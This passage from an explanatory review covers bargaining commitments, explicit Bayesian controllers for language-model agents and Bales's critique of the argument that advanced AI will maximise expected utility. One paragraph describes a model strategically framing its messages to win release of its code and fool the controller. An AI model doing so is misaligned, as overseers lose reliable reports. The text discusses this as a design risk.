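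Clifton has suggested that agents could commit in advance to agree on a model with whomever they meet and then divide the gains by a standard formula. In an exchange in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, Daniel Kokotajlo said this seemed reasonable but worried about otherwise cooperative agents that might not want to agree on a model. He added that other commitments had seemed good at first but turned out to be dangerous. Clifton hoped that an agent could keep its commitment flexible enough to be persuaded by good reasons, but admitted that it wasn't clear how.

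Negotiation is nevertheless one of the better cases for explicit numbers. Two agents can't average their estimates unless they can state them, whereas a single agent may do well with beliefs that nobody can read. The numbers also have to represent what the agents want. Clifton's 2020 paper acknowledges that some AI systems may run on a messy set of rules of thumb that is hard to capture in a utility function. An agent might have little reason to keep a bargain based on a poor summary of its preferences.

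### Wrong models and borrowed evidence

A controller can assign probabilities only to the possibilities in its model. In the website example, suppose the real cause is an expired security certificate, which isn't one of the controller's three explanations. The logs contain a message that would appear 1% of the time with a memory leak and 0.1% of the time with either of the other two explanations. If the controller started with equal credences, it will now be 83% confident of a memory leak, though none of the three fits the message well. This is Greco's problem of choosing a small world, which people face too.

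Papamarkou and colleagues recommend regularly comparing the controller's predictions with what happened, and having it update its beliefs more slowly or hand over to a person when the two stop matching. This helps if similar tasks come up often and someone finds out the right answers. An explicit model also makes some failures easier to detect. The controller can calculate that the message was unlikely under all three causes and treat this as a warning. But any sufficiently detailed log is unlikely, so the controller would have to compare the probability with what is normal for such logs. For a rare disaster, there may be no record to check against.

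Correlated evidence is a more ordinary danger. The tests in the table were independent, but if the second test is the same language model checking the code again, it may well miss the same faults. If it always does, the second pass adds no evidence, and the credence should stay at 94.1%. A controller that treated each pass as independent evidence would raise its credence to 98.5%, then 99.6%, and become practically certain after enough repetitions of the same check.

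As a remedy, Papamarkou and colleagues suggest raising the strength of each piece of evidence to a power α, usually below 1 for an unreliable or repetitive source. A pass on the test multiplies the odds that the code works by 4. With α at 0.5, it multiplies them by 4^0.5 = 2, so the second pass would take the odds from 16:1 to 32:1, a probability of 97%. This is still too high if the second check adds nothing and too low if it is independent. The right value of α has to come from past results, and Papamarkou and colleagues list pooling evidence from overlapping sources among the problems that need more research.

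### Unknown utilities and unread beliefs

The table also depended on knowing how much faulty code would cost. With tests at £20, releasing the code after one pass was right if the loss was £300, but a serious mistake if it was £3,000. Papamarkou and colleagues propose treating costs and utilities as uncertain too. If losses of £300 and £3,000 are equally likely, the controller should use the average, £1,650, and would then require two passes before releasing the code. The researchers would also let users adjust simple settings, such as how confident the agent must be before it acts, and have the controller learn from feedback.

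Learning utilities from feedback brings back the difficulties of inferring what people want, discussed in the ninth section. However, any agent that decides when to stop testing is trading off costs against mistakes, whether or not anyone has written the trade-off down. An engineer can at least notice and correct a figure of £300 in a settings file. This is a good reply for narrow tasks where people broadly agree about the costs. It is much weaker for an agent that is supposed to run a company or advise a government, because the file will probably leave out things that are hard to price.

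Another objection is that agents can learn to act well without calculating with explicit beliefs. In *reinforcement learning*, for example, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. It may never represent competing hypotheses about the world. Papamarkou and colleagues accept this. They also accept that instructing a language model in plain words works well for short tasks where mistakes are easy to fix.

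Papamarkou and colleagues support their position with a study in which Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks with a memory on many related tasks. The networks came to predict almost as well as an ideal Bayesian agent, as though their memories held beliefs that they updated with each new piece of evidence. This shows that Bayesian behaviour can arise in a deep learning system, but it also weakens the case for writing the beliefs down, because the networks did well without anyone doing so. An explicit controller can also offer a record that people can inspect, and costs that they can change without retraining anything.

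That advantage depends on whether the recorded beliefs determine the agent's actions. Yamin and colleagues found that language models' diagnoses contained information missing from their stated probabilities, so asking a model for a number provides limited reassurance if nothing ties its actions to that number. In a system with a separate controller, the program ensures that the number determines the action. The controller also keeps a single running probability, which avoids the contradictions that Filbry and colleagues found when they questioned models in separate conversations.

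A controller that keeps explicit beliefs still gets its evidence from the models. Papamarkou and colleagues warn that agents can be systematically overconfident about their chances of success, and say the controller should correct for this using past results. They also note that some messages may be strategically framed. To get its code released, a model could describe it in whatever terms had led to approval before, and the controller's records would show a high credence and a sensible decision. Explicit beliefs make only the last step of the reasoning easy to check, because the earlier steps remain hidden inside the model.

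### Will advanced AI maximise expected utility anyway?

If all sufficiently capable agents ended up maximising expected utility, these design choices might make little difference in the long run. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a simple argument that they will, inspired by the AI theorists Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this argument, an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory is open to a money pump, like the student in the fifth section. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and a competent agent would avoid such exploitation, so advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and act as if it were maximising expected utility.

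Bales thinks every step fails. First, no one has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. Suppose an agent prefers £10 to £5 but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for a chance of getting £10. It would pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten risk of death, and would pay the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be odd, but the agent gets a lower risk of death for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss.

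Competent agents may also have better uses for their effort than making themselves immune to money pumps. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose a board of three is choosing a site for a new office. Alice ranks Leeds first, York second and Hull third. Bob's order is York, Hull, Leeds, and Carol's is Hull, Leeds, York. Two of the three prefer Leeds to York, two prefer York to Hull, and two prefer Hull to Leeds. A trader could in principle pump money out of this board, but companies run this way survive strong competition. Bales admits that the comparison is only suggestive.

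Immunity to money pumps has little benefit if nobody can run one against the agent. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still fall victim to fraud, threats or someone who knows more about the stock market, and its developers might do better to teach it about those. Full immunity may also be impossible to compute, for the reasons in the seventh section. And an AI with circular preferences might not want to remove them when it trains its successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the last preference might pay to exchange C for A, which the first AI would regard as paying for a worse outcome.

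Bales's last objection is the most damaging. Suppose an agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. It seems to have wasted three pence. But it might value a banana most at the time of the first swap, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, in which case it has maximised its utility. If we have enough freedom in choosing the utilities, we can describe *any* behaviour as maximising expected utility, so we can't predict anything from the claim that advanced AI will do this.

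We can make the claim informative by restricting what the agent might value, for example to fruit and money regardless of the time. The agent has then clearly lost three pence. But this restriction is a substantial assumption about what future AI systems will want, and the argument was attractive because it seemed not to need one. Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that competition and training will probably push AI systems towards avoiding losses like these, especially in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them. How closely they will come to resemble expected utility maximisers is uncertain, and it may be more important to know their goals.

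Even the original argument would only have shown that we can model advanced AI as if it maximised expected utility. If Bales is right that even this isn't guaranteed, building an agent that explicitly maximises expected utility could change how it behaves. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees a danger in its own proposal to train agents to write down a model and a utility function for negotiations. Such an agent might start using them elsewhere, and so single-mindedly pursue a badly chosen utility function where it would otherwise have followed more ordinary habits.
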